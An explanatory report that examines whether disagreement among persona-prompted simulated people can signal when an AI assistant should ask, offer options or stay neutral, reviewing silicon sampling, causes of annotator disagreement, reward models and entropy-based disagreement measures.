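# Disagreement among simulated people as a signal for an AI assistant to ask, offer options or stay neutral

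## What is the proposal, and what must be true for it to work?

A user can tell a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to answer a question as a nurse, a retired farmer or a committed Republican. Researchers call this instruction a persona prompt. By asking a model the same question under many persona prompts, they get a panel of simulated people whose answers they can count and compare, much as a pollster would.

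The proposal is for the assistant to treat the spread of those answers as a warning sign. It answers when the simulated people agree, but when they differ it defers to the user by asking for information it lacks, laying out options or declining to pick a side.

Assistants seldom hesitate unless something prompts them to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared human and model choices about which patient should receive an organ, found that models tend to give a single decisive answer where people would waver. Models also tend to answer ambiguous questions directly. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), more than 94% of model replies went straight to an answer, and 15–20% gave no hint that the question had more than one reading. When the researchers asked for a single sentence, the model dropped the clarifying context in four cases out of five.

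### Three example questions

The question *Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift?* is an underspecified request. Tastes differ, but the bigger problem is that the right choice depends on what the recipient already wears, and the user has not said. The assistant could probably settle it by asking one short question.

If a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, the disagreement would remain even if they supplied every personal detail, because it comes from what people value. In a late August poll, two in three Britons supported legalisation in principle, though support shifted with the circumstances (Ipsos, 2026, *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle*). A third of the public want the law to change only if end-of-life care also gets more money (Fox, 2026, *Third of public back assisted dying law only with more palliative funding*). The UK government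 stayed neutral on the bill and left politicians to vote by conscience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK lawmakers to make new attempt to legalize assisted dying*.

*Do vaccines cause autism?* They do not, and the evidence is extensive. Yet in an August 2026 survey summarised in *New poll on vaccines and autism* (Simpson, 2026), 32% of US adults believed in the link or were unsure, while 68% rejected it. *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* (Altman, 2026) draws on polling by the health research organisation KFF and concludes that only a very small share of the public holds definite anti-vaccine views, while far more people are uncertain.

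A contested question is one on which informed, reasonable people give different answers, such as the question of assisted dying. The vaccine question is not contested in this sense, even if polls show disagreement. People mostly agree on the necklace question once they know who the necklace is for.

### The procedure, step by step

Take the necklace. An assistant following the proposal would work through six steps before replying.

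1. It chooses the stakeholders, the people whom the question affects or interests. These might be the recipient, the giver, a jeweller and a few friends with different tastes.
2. It writes a persona prompt for each of them.
3. It puts the same question to every simulated stakeholder and collects the answers.
4. It scores their disagreement. Six votes for gold and four for silver make up a response distribution, the share of people who give each answer, and a formula such as variance or entropy turns that distribution into one number.
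5. It compares the number with a threshold that someone has fixed beforehand.
6. Below the threshold it answers. Above it, it defers, in this case by asking what the recipient usually wears.

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) applied the first four steps to a different kind of question: which risks an AI system poses. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list nine stakeholders for each of three systems. For a tool that decides whether a patient needs surgery, these ranged from surgeons and radiologists to family members and hospital administrators. They then used a model to identify which risks from a standard catalogue applied from each stakeholder's position, and kept only the risks that appeared under every rewording that produced any. They counted a conflict whenever two stakeholders differed over a risk. Conflicts arose over 10 of 47 risks for the surgery tool, 14 of 25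 for a self-driving vehicle and 20 of 30 for a fraud detector.

Those rates depend considerably on the scoring rule. A single dissenter among nine counts as a conflict, so a longer list of stakeholders will tend to produce more conflicts even if opinion is no more divided. The rates also measure disagreement only among simulated stakeholders, so they don't show whether real surgeons and patients would disagree about the same risks.

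*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* includes an example of the last two steps in a prompt that tells the model to abstain if fewer than seven of ten candidate answers are consistent. But these are answers to a factual question rather than the views of ten people, so there is no reason to expect seven to be the right number for a panel.

The panel descends from a survey research method that Argyle, Busby and colleagues proposed in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They used a language model to build what they called a silicon sample, a set of model-generated answers that replaces a human survey sample. For each of thousands of real participants in American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue the text. They aimed to match the overall distribution of responses and did not expect to reproduce any one person's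 reply. For the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump's share was 43.2% in the silicon sample and 47.7% among the human respondents. The method depends on what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which patterns of attitude and background in the model mirror those in human groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that later evidence on algorithmic fidelity is mixed and varies from item to item.

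The arithmetic of a silicon sample shows why the choice of stakeholders matters so much:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory)

The sum runs over all backstories. The model supplies the first factor, which is how likely a person with a given backstory is to give the answer. Argyle and colleagues took the second factor, how common each backstory is, from a nationally representative survey. A panel of stakeholders has no such survey to set its weights. If nine stakeholders get one vote each, hospital administrators count for as much as nurses, and the result doesn't describe any actual population. Equal votes may be defensible on an ethical question, where every affected party arguably deserves a hearing, but the score then no longer estimates how divided the public is.

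Whoever builds the panel faces further choices at almost every step. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) highlights the choice of model, its temperature (how random its output is) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and the handling of the answer scale. Another choice is how to collect the answers. Most researchers ask for a few at a time and reset the model in between, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) compared this with asking a persona the whole questionnaire at once. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, collecting a simulated respondent's 27 answers took about 20 seconds and cost about one cent with resets, compared with about 3 seconds and half a cent when asking everything at once. Expense is therefore a weak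 objection to running a panel occasionally, but running one before every reply would multiply a product's running costs.

### Misses, false alarms and calibration

The panel can fail to flag a contested question (a miss), and the assistant then answers as though it were settled. The panel can also flag an uncontested question (a false alarm). Lowering the level of disagreement needed to flag a question reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

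The share of false flags depends heavily on how common contested questions are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions are contested, and a panel flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It catches 80 contested questions and misses 20, but it also flags 90 uncontested ones, so more than half of its flags are false. A false flag would briefly annoy the user asking about necklaces, but on vaccines it could do harm, because a neutral reply would lend weight to a false claim. The people most likely to receive that reply may also be the most receptive to it. KFF (2026) found that belief in vaccine myths is generally more common among adults who often turn to AI or social media with health questions.

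A threshold also requires a calibrated score, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that a question is contested, about seven in ten of the questions given that figure should turn out to be contested. A six-to-four vote among the simulated people cannot be treated as a probability until someone has checked such scores against real cases.

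*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) showed both kinds of error in a small test. Seven older models rated, as men and as women, how harmful various claims would be to particular groups. The researchers expected the simulated men and women to agree on trivial statements such as "A circle is round" and, based on earlier survey research, to differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. Three versions of GPT-3.5 showed a gap on abortion but also a statistically significant one on the trivial statements, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral showed no significant gap on either.

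The GPT-3.5 result is less of a problem if the assistant uses a threshold. The gaps were between 0.20 and 0.38 points on trivial statements and between 1.09 and 2.09 on abortion, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have sorted the two topics correctly in all three versions. The Llama 3 result is worse because the gap was larger on the trivial statements (0.13) than on abortion (0.06), so no cut-off could flag abortion without also flagging the trivial statements.

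### A published relative: opinion fuzzing

In December 2025 Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, published a proposal called "opinion fuzzing". A model's judgement changes with the wording of the prompt and the perspective it is told to adopt, and different models give different judgements. Gooen suggests deliberately varying the wording, perspective and model, then studying the spread of answers. In an invented example, a user wants to know whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single query might return "about 65%". Twenty phrasings put to five models under four personas, 400 queries in all, might return a median of 62% and a range from 35% to 85%. Gooen estimates that 400 short queries would cost between 11 cents and about four dollars, depending on the model. In a more speculative version, a model plans the queries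 itself, starting broadly and then following up on anything that looks odd.

Gooen's approach closely resembles the panel, but he wants to make judgements better calibrated and understand why they vary, whereas the panel is meant to signal when an assistant should hold back. Mixing models, phrasings and personas also makes the spread harder to interpret, since a wide range may reflect a badly worded prompt rather than differences between people.

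Gooen cites forecasting competitions on the platform Metaculus, where winning entrants commonly averaged several model runs. This supports averaging, but it does not show that the spread among personas is informative. Gooen acknowledges that simulated personas may fail to capture real expert disagreement and that the idea needs testing before personas become a core part of the method. Models that learned from similar data may also share the same errors, so their answers can be close together and still wrong. For purely factual questions, Gooen advises looking the answer up, which would keep the vaccine question away from a panel, provided the assistant recognises it as factual.

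### The four claims

The proposal depends on four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

1. Panel disagreement tracks human disagreement.
2. Human disagreement marks the questions on which an assistant should defer.
3. The assistant can choose the right form of deferring.
4. The panel does better than simply asking the model whether people would disagree.

A panel can track human disagreement without reproducing the exact percentages, as long as it ranks questions in roughly the right order, from those that hardly divide people to those that divide them deeply. This matters because simulated people are usually too alike. Lam and colleagues found that their silicon samples understated the variance of opinion in Singapore, and all five models tested in *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave much less varied answers than humans did. A lower threshold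 for disagreement would correct for this compression if it were the same on every question, but not if it is severe on some questions and mild on others, because the ranking itself would then be unreliable. There is reason to fear that the compression is uneven. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites simulated political debates in which role-playing models drifted from their assigned personas towards the model's own default positions, so agreement in such a panel may only reflect those defaults.

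Even a perfect measure of human disagreement might be the wrong thing to act on. About two thirds of British adults take the same side on assisted dying, and 68% of American adults take the same side on the vaccine question. Any score based on a two-way split would be almost the same for both, yet an assistant should answer the vaccine question plainly. Disagreement is also common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that human annotators disagreed about which of two model responses was better in more than 30% of examples, and an assistant that deferred that often would be tiresome to use.

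The assistant needs more information than the disagreement score to choose between asking, offering options and staying neutral. If a user choosing a gift asks "Gold or silver?", the assistant should ask about the recipient. If a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, a clarifying question does little, but an account of the main positions, and of the conditions on which many people's support depends, might help. Both questions could get the same score. The simulated stakeholders' reasons distinguish the two cases, so a panel that records only votes leaves out the information the assistant needs to choose its response.

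Panels have so far done worst in comparisons with simply asking the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The researchers had 100 personas each answer every question, then used a single request with no personas to ask the model what share of the population would choose each answer. The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey, was 0.46 for the panel and 0.22 for the single request. Drawing the personas from the survey's respondents did not help. Part of the problem is that the simulated people hardly vary their answers. Over 50 repetitions, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Jang and colleagues link this rigidity to instruction tuning,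 the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

GPT-4o is an old model, but the single request had the same advantage with three smaller open models on a further set of questions. The panel could still be useful for ranking questions by how much they divide people. The experiment measured how well each method recovered the percentages, and a panel that exaggerated every majority to a similar degree could have a large error and still rank the questions correctly. Anyone who relies on that possibility needs to demonstrate it, because the panel takes a hundred calls per question and the single request takes one.

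## Why do people disagree about an answer, and what should an assistant do in each case?

Even if a panel of simulated people correctly ranks questions from least to most divisive, the assistant still has to work out why people disagree, because the cause determines which reply would help. Nearly all the evidence on causes comes from human annotators, who label texts or compare chatbot replies for researchers and AI companies. This evidence can help show whether and how an assistant should defer when people disagree, but not whether simulated people disagree on the same questions as real people.

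### Five causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | What would end the disagreement | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Is gold or silver better for a gift? | A fact that the user knows | Ask, or give an answer for each case |
| Taste | Which of two poems is better? | Nothing, but the user's own liking is enough | Choose one and make it easy to change |
| Conflicting values | Should assisted dying be legal? | Nothing that the user could add | Set out the main positions and their reasons |
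| Different beliefs about facts | Do vaccines cause autism? | Evidence | State the evidence and how strong it is |
| Carelessness or error | Someone misreads the question | A second, more careful look | Discard the faulty answers, then reply as usual |

Disagreements about taste and about values can both persist after people have shared everything they know, but they differ in whom the answer affects. Someone buying a necklace for themselves can choose silver because they like it. A law on assisted dying would also affect patients and doctors, so one person's opinion isn't enough to settle what it should be.

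The assistant can respond in the wrong way when it mistakes one cause of disagreement for another. For instance, if it takes a few garbled answers for a clash of values, it will treat an uncontroversial question as controversial.

People who manage annotation projects face the same problem. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers. They argue that problems that look alike in the results need different remedies, such as retraining careless annotators or rewriting vague instructions. They cite managers who blamed low agreement on carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when the instructions or the material were more likely at fault. They also identify answers from the wrong people as a problem, which applies directly to simulated panels. Their example is AI-generated answers to a task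 meant to elicit human preferences, which they count as a fault whatever the answers are.

People who share the same values can still disagree when they lack context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text containing a reclaimed slur, a word that the insulted group now uses for itself. Whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and annotators who see only the words have to guess.

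Some differing answers do not conflict. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on what they were labelling. They then reviewed their apparent disagreements. After they corrected mistakes and set aside cases where they accepted both answers as right, agreement was at least 72% for each kind of label. A panel that collects free-text answers could inflate its disagreement score in the same way. For example, a jeweller who points out that silver tarnishes does not contradict a friend who says that the recipient loves silver.

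### What divides people when they compare replies

*Diverging Preferences* counts the causes of disagreement over requests that come mainly from real users. It uses two datasets of preference pairs, where each pair has a user's prompt and two candidate replies. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair chose the reply they preferred or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each reply's helpfulness from one to five. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two replies' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

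A preference counted as diverging when annotators disagreed about which of two replies was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one reply and another significantly preferred the other.

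The researchers read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Category | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
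| Task underspecification | Which reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed the reply should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
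| Capabilities | Whether the assistant can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake or invented fact matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes. The samples are small, so the lowest percentages represent only a few pairs.

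Style is the largest source of disagreement in both datasets, and unclear requests account for about a fifth of diverging pairs. Moral disagreement appears mainly in the categories that involve safety and refusals. These categories are much more common in MultiPref, which draws some of its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built for training models to be harmless. Even there, annotators disagreed far more often about how to refuse than about whether to refuse.

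If everyday requests resemble these, a panel would mostly flag disagreements that the assistant could resolve with a small adjustment, such as shortening the reply, dropping the bullet points or offering to explain further. A neutral survey of viewpoints would be an odd response to someone who wants a simple explanation of Schrödinger's cat, as one MultiPref prompt does.

That conclusion depends on what the panel votes on. MultiPref includes the necklace question, with one reply that listed factors to consider in 356 words and another that said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The researchers attributed the annotators' disagreement to verbosity, so it doesn't measure how many people would choose gold. Disputes about length may well dominate if simulated people compare draft replies, as the annotators did, but votes between gold and silver cannot reveal them.

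### Reward models and model judges

Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, which scores candidate replies so that the assistant can learn to produce ones that score well. In the standard Bradley–Terry design, each reply gets a single score r, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

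When annotators disagree about which of two replies is better, a reward model should ideally give the replies similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, and found score gaps much like those on pairs where annotators agreed. This was true even when the models were trained on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's. A related design, trained on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they were sharply split and 0.86 when most called a tie. An assistant trained on such scores learns to favor the reply that one side prefers.

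A single score has a more basic weakness too. The right gap is about zero when half the annotators love each reply, and also when nobody can tell the replies apart. The researchers therefore trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each reply, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To find divided pairs, they calculated

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a weight that they tuned on separate data. A low value means that the average scores are close compared with how widely people vary, which suggests a split.

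They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen sharply divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The best distribution models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than single-score models trained on the same data, and they were almost as good or better at predicting which reply people preferred. Their detection is still weak, since they rank the wrong pair as more divisive more than a third of the time.

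Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness by sorting prompts into those with one correct answer and those with several. An existing reward model's predictions correlated with human preferences at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer, but at 0.57 on those with several, which made up 106 of the 150 test examples. They then asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times and used the split in its votes to set how far apart the reward model should score the two responses. The correlation rose to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and hardly changed on the rest. Ten votes from one model are like a panel without personas, so the result suggests that even a crude simulated split carries some information. However, the human benchmark was also an estimate, because three annotators guessed how ten people would vote.

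Developers also use language models as judges to compare assistants, but these judges' verdicts rarely reflect disagreement among annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model given a widely used judging prompt declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When annotators were split between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge picked the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified prompts from another dataset, replies that offered several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

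The researchers saw the same pattern in WildBench, a benchmark of prompts from real conversations. They used a distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts. For 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured compliance every time. On six underspecified prompts, one of the competing models asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five times.

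A judge that grades a single reply counts the delay a question causes but misses the better answer that might follow, because it never sees what the user would have said next. Developers who tune an assistant to be preferred by such a judge will therefore discourage it from asking questions, which would undercut the use of a panel to decide when it should ask.

### Why a single score cannot identify the cause

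A disagreement score depends only on how many people gave each answer, so the assisted-dying and vaccine polls would score almost the same. Telling the causes of disagreement apart takes more information.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking people the same question twice can separate real differences of opinion from ambiguity. They expected people with real differences of opinion to stick to their answers and people facing an ambiguous item to waver. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 texts, 50 for each of four tasks such as spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. Two experts then classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Neither agreement between workers nor each worker's consistency differed significantly across the three classes. However, the experts hardly agreed on the classes, with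 a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, so the theory may be wrong or the experts' classes may have been too unreliable to test it.

In the same experiment, much of the apparent disagreement between people may have been individual inconsistency. Two workers gave different labels about 33% of the time, but a single worker contradicted their own earlier label about 26% of the time. The experiment deliberately used texts that had divided earlier annotators, and opinions on something like assisted dying are presumably steadier. Even so, testing a panel against human disagreement partly means testing it against noise in people's answers.

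Asking people to explain their answers has proved more useful than asking them the same question again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the anonymized explanations, including their own. In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second said that they can cost as much as five dollars. One annotator had marked the second sentence as following from the first, but all four later rejected the explanation, including its writer.

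Agreement among annotators started at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels for which the original annotator still stood by an explanation, and to 0.69 when they kept those that most of the other annotators accepted. The remaining disagreement was more likely to be legitimate, because people had seen the other side's reasons and still found more than one label defensible.

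A panel could copy this procedure by having each simulated stakeholder give a reason and then judge everyone's reasons in a fresh session. The experiment does not show that this would work for personas. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, and the same model would be judging the reasons it wrote.

Another clue is who disagrees with whom. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence and whether whole groups consistently give different labels, so it can filter out spam while keeping group differences. If simulated nurses and surgeons differed consistently across related questions, their roles would be a more likely explanation than chance.

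The usual demographic groups may not explain disagreement well, though. *Who and What?* (2026) found that differences in labels may come more from how individual annotators react to particular items than from the annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report that moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geography or culture does. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators by how often they agreed with one another rather than by demographics. A panel's designer could group simulated people the same way, using their past votes, if they had answered enough questions.

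### The necklace and assisted dying

Suppose a panel splits six to four over the necklace, and the panelists keep mentioning what the recipient usually wears. They disagree because they lack context, so the assistant should ask which metal the recipient usually wears. To avoid delaying the user, it can instead give a conditional answer and suggest matching the metal the recipient wears most. If the user replies that the recipient wears both, any remaining disagreement is a matter of taste, and the assistant can recommend one.

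The same split over assisted dying is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. One simulated stakeholder might say that dying patients have a right to choose, and another that the state should never help to end a life. Their values conflict, so the user needs a fair account of both positions. A third might oppose legalisation because they expect relatives to pressure patients. That objection is partly a factual prediction, so the assistant should report what has happened in places that allow assisted dying.

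A fourth might support a law only for people with a terminal illness. The question did not specify which law, so the assistant can explain how opinion changes with the law's conditions. A fifth might have confused assisted dying with withdrawing treatment, in which case their vote should not count.

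## How is disagreement in a simulated panel measured?

The assistant needs a formula to turn the simulated stakeholders' answers into a disagreement score. The simplest formulas measure how spread out the answers are. A more informative method also distinguishes people who hold firm, opposing views from people who are undecided. Researchers have mostly used such scores to catch a model's mistakes, so their experiments give little direct evidence about the first of the four claims, that panel disagreement tracks human disagreement.

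### Variance, entropy and distance

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the share of answers that are yes. The variance is

p(1 − p)

The disagreement score is 0 when everyone agrees and peaks at 0.25 when the panel splits evenly. The same formula works for a choice between gold and silver. The six-to-four necklace vote scores 0.24, close to the maximum, while a nine-to-one vote scores 0.09.

Entropy works for any number of options. If pᵢ is the share of answers that choose option i, the entropy in bits is

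H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a six-to-four vote has 0.97 bits and a nine-to-one vote has 0.47 bits. The maximum entropy for n options is log₂ n, so a question with four options can reach 2 bits. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) divides entropy by this maximum, which puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale from 0 to 1.

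Entropy can mislead on a rating scale because it doesn't depend on the order of the options. Suppose half of a panel strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees. The entropy is 1 bit, the same as if half agreed and half strongly agreed. The same study therefore uses a separate measure, dissention, for rating scales. The variance of the ratings also distinguishes the two cases. With the options numbered from 1 to 5, it is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

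Free-text answers have no fixed options to count, so researchers compare them in pairs. For n answers, the mean pairwise distance is

D = 1 − (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where s(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the similarity of answers i and j. A common way to calculate similarity is to have a model convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compare the lists. If the answers are plain votes, s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and D is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. The necklace vote gives 0.48, exactly twice its variance.

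Overall similarity between answers is a risky stand-in for agreement. "Buy gold, it will suit her" and "Buy silver, it will suit her" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together even though the advice conflicts. Two answers that recommend gold for unrelated reasons may be further apart. If the assistant only needs to know which metal people chose, it is safer to extract the choice from each answer and calculate the entropy of those choices.

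### Undecided people and opposed people

Two hypothetical panels each have two simulated people who answer a yes-or-no question many times. In the opposed panel, one person says yes 90% of the time and the other 10%. In the undecided panel, both say yes half of the time. Each panel gives 50% yes overall and so has a total entropy of 1 bit, but only the people in the opposed panel differ from each other.

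The following formula separates the two cases:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + JSD

K is the number of personas, pₖ is the response distribution of persona k over repeated answers, and p̄ is the average of those distributions. The first term on the right is within-persona uncertainty, the average entropy of each persona's own answers. The second term is between-persona uncertainty, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD).

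| Panel | How often each person says yes | Total entropy | Within personas | Between personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Undecided | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Completely opposed | 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

The JSD measures how far each persona's distribution lies from the panel's average:

JSD = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ pₖ(i) log₂ [pₖ(i) / p̄(i)]

For the person who says yes 90% of the time, the inner sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. The other person's sum is the same by symmetry, so the average is also 0.53. This equals the total entropy minus the within-persona entropy because the logarithm of the ratio is log₂ pₖ(i) − log₂ p̄(i). When the inner sums are averaged over the personas, the first term gives minus the within-persona entropy, and the second term, with its minus sign, gives the total entropy.

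The JSD is also the mutual information between persona and answer, as *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes for the equivalent case of several models. Mutual information is how much the uncertainty about an answer falls when someone learns who gave it. In the opposed panel, an anonymous answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Knowing who gave it reduces this by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. In the undecided panel, knowing who gave the answer doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

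*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the JSD to measure how much a model's next-word probabilities change when the prompt includes details about a person's identity.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) shows that variance splits in a similar way. If pₖ is now the share of yes answers from persona k, the total variance is the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) plus the variance of pₖ across personas. For the opposed panel, that is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The between-persona part makes up 64% of the variance but 53% of the entropy, so a threshold on this share must be set separately for each measure.

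Distinguishing wavering within each simulated person from disagreement between them could help an assistant choose how to defer. If every simulated friend wavers between gold and silver, the prompts may lack a fact that would settle the matter, and the assistant should ask for it. If the simulated people firmly disagree, more information from the user may not reconcile them. Firm disagreement is only a clue, because a simulated doctor and a simulated vaccine sceptic would also firmly disagree, even though the evidence supports the doctor.

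The split also depends on how precisely the persona prompts describe people. Suppose half of all nurses firmly support assisted dying and half firmly oppose it. An accurate simulation of "a nurse" would produce each answer half the time, and all of the resulting entropy would count as within-persona uncertainty, even though no real nurse is undecided. If the designer replaced the nurse with a religious nurse and a secular one whose views differed, some of that entropy would move to the between-persona term.

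People can disagree without being very unsure. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked five annotators whether one sentence followed from another and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. A faithful simulation of those annotators would have a sizeable between-persona term.

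### Why the split is hard to estimate

If each persona answers once, the assistant can calculate only the total entropy. To split it, the assistant can ask each persona several times, but asking ten personas ten times each takes 100 calls. Reading the probability that the model assigns to each option takes fewer calls. Riedler and colleagues did this with open models, but companies don't always reveal these probabilities for commercial models.

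Repeated calls can also badly understate within-persona uncertainty. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the average entropy of a persona's repeated answers was only 9% of the maximum for a five-point scale. The same problem occurs without personas. When the researchers told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature to add randomness is not a practical fix, because on some tasks the model favoured one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2.

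This rigidity distorts the between-persona term as well. Suppose one simulated person should say yes 60% of the time and another 40%. The true split is 0.97 bits within personas and 0.03 between them, so the two people barely differ. A model that always gives each person's likelier answer would produce one yes and one no every time, and the formula would attribute the whole bit to differences between personas. If both people should say yes 60% of the time, the same model would always answer yes and show no uncertainty, although the true uncertainty is 0.97 bits.

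Too few repeats can also exaggerate the differences between personas. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 16 personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better by cooperating. Each persona played six games in each of four conditions. When Nakajima treated the observed cooperation rates as exact, differences between personas accounted for 85–96% of the variation. But a persona that cooperates in all six games might not always do so. Allowing for this lowered the share to 63–71% under one standard statistical assumption and 47–53% under another. Six repeats were therefore too few to establish whether most of the variation came from differences between personas.

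For free text, a designer can compare similarities instead of entropies. *Back in Style* (2026), which examines simulated customers, takes the average similarity among a persona's own conversations and subtracts their average similarity to other personas' conversations. All the conversations are very alike because they share a customer-service tone, so only the gap between the two averages shows whether a persona is distinctive. If the gap is zero or negative, the measure does not distinguish that persona from the others.

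### Where these methods come from

Learning from disagreement predates language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed a way to choose which examples people should label. Several models that fit the existing labels predict labels for new examples, and a person labels the examples where the predictions differ, since these labels will rule out the most models.

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply a similar idea to neural networks. Engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and treat disagreement among the copies as a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

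Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for language models in 2023. A single model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. The score is the entropy across the groups. *DiscoUQ* (2026) analyses the content of the conflicting answers as well as how the votes are split.

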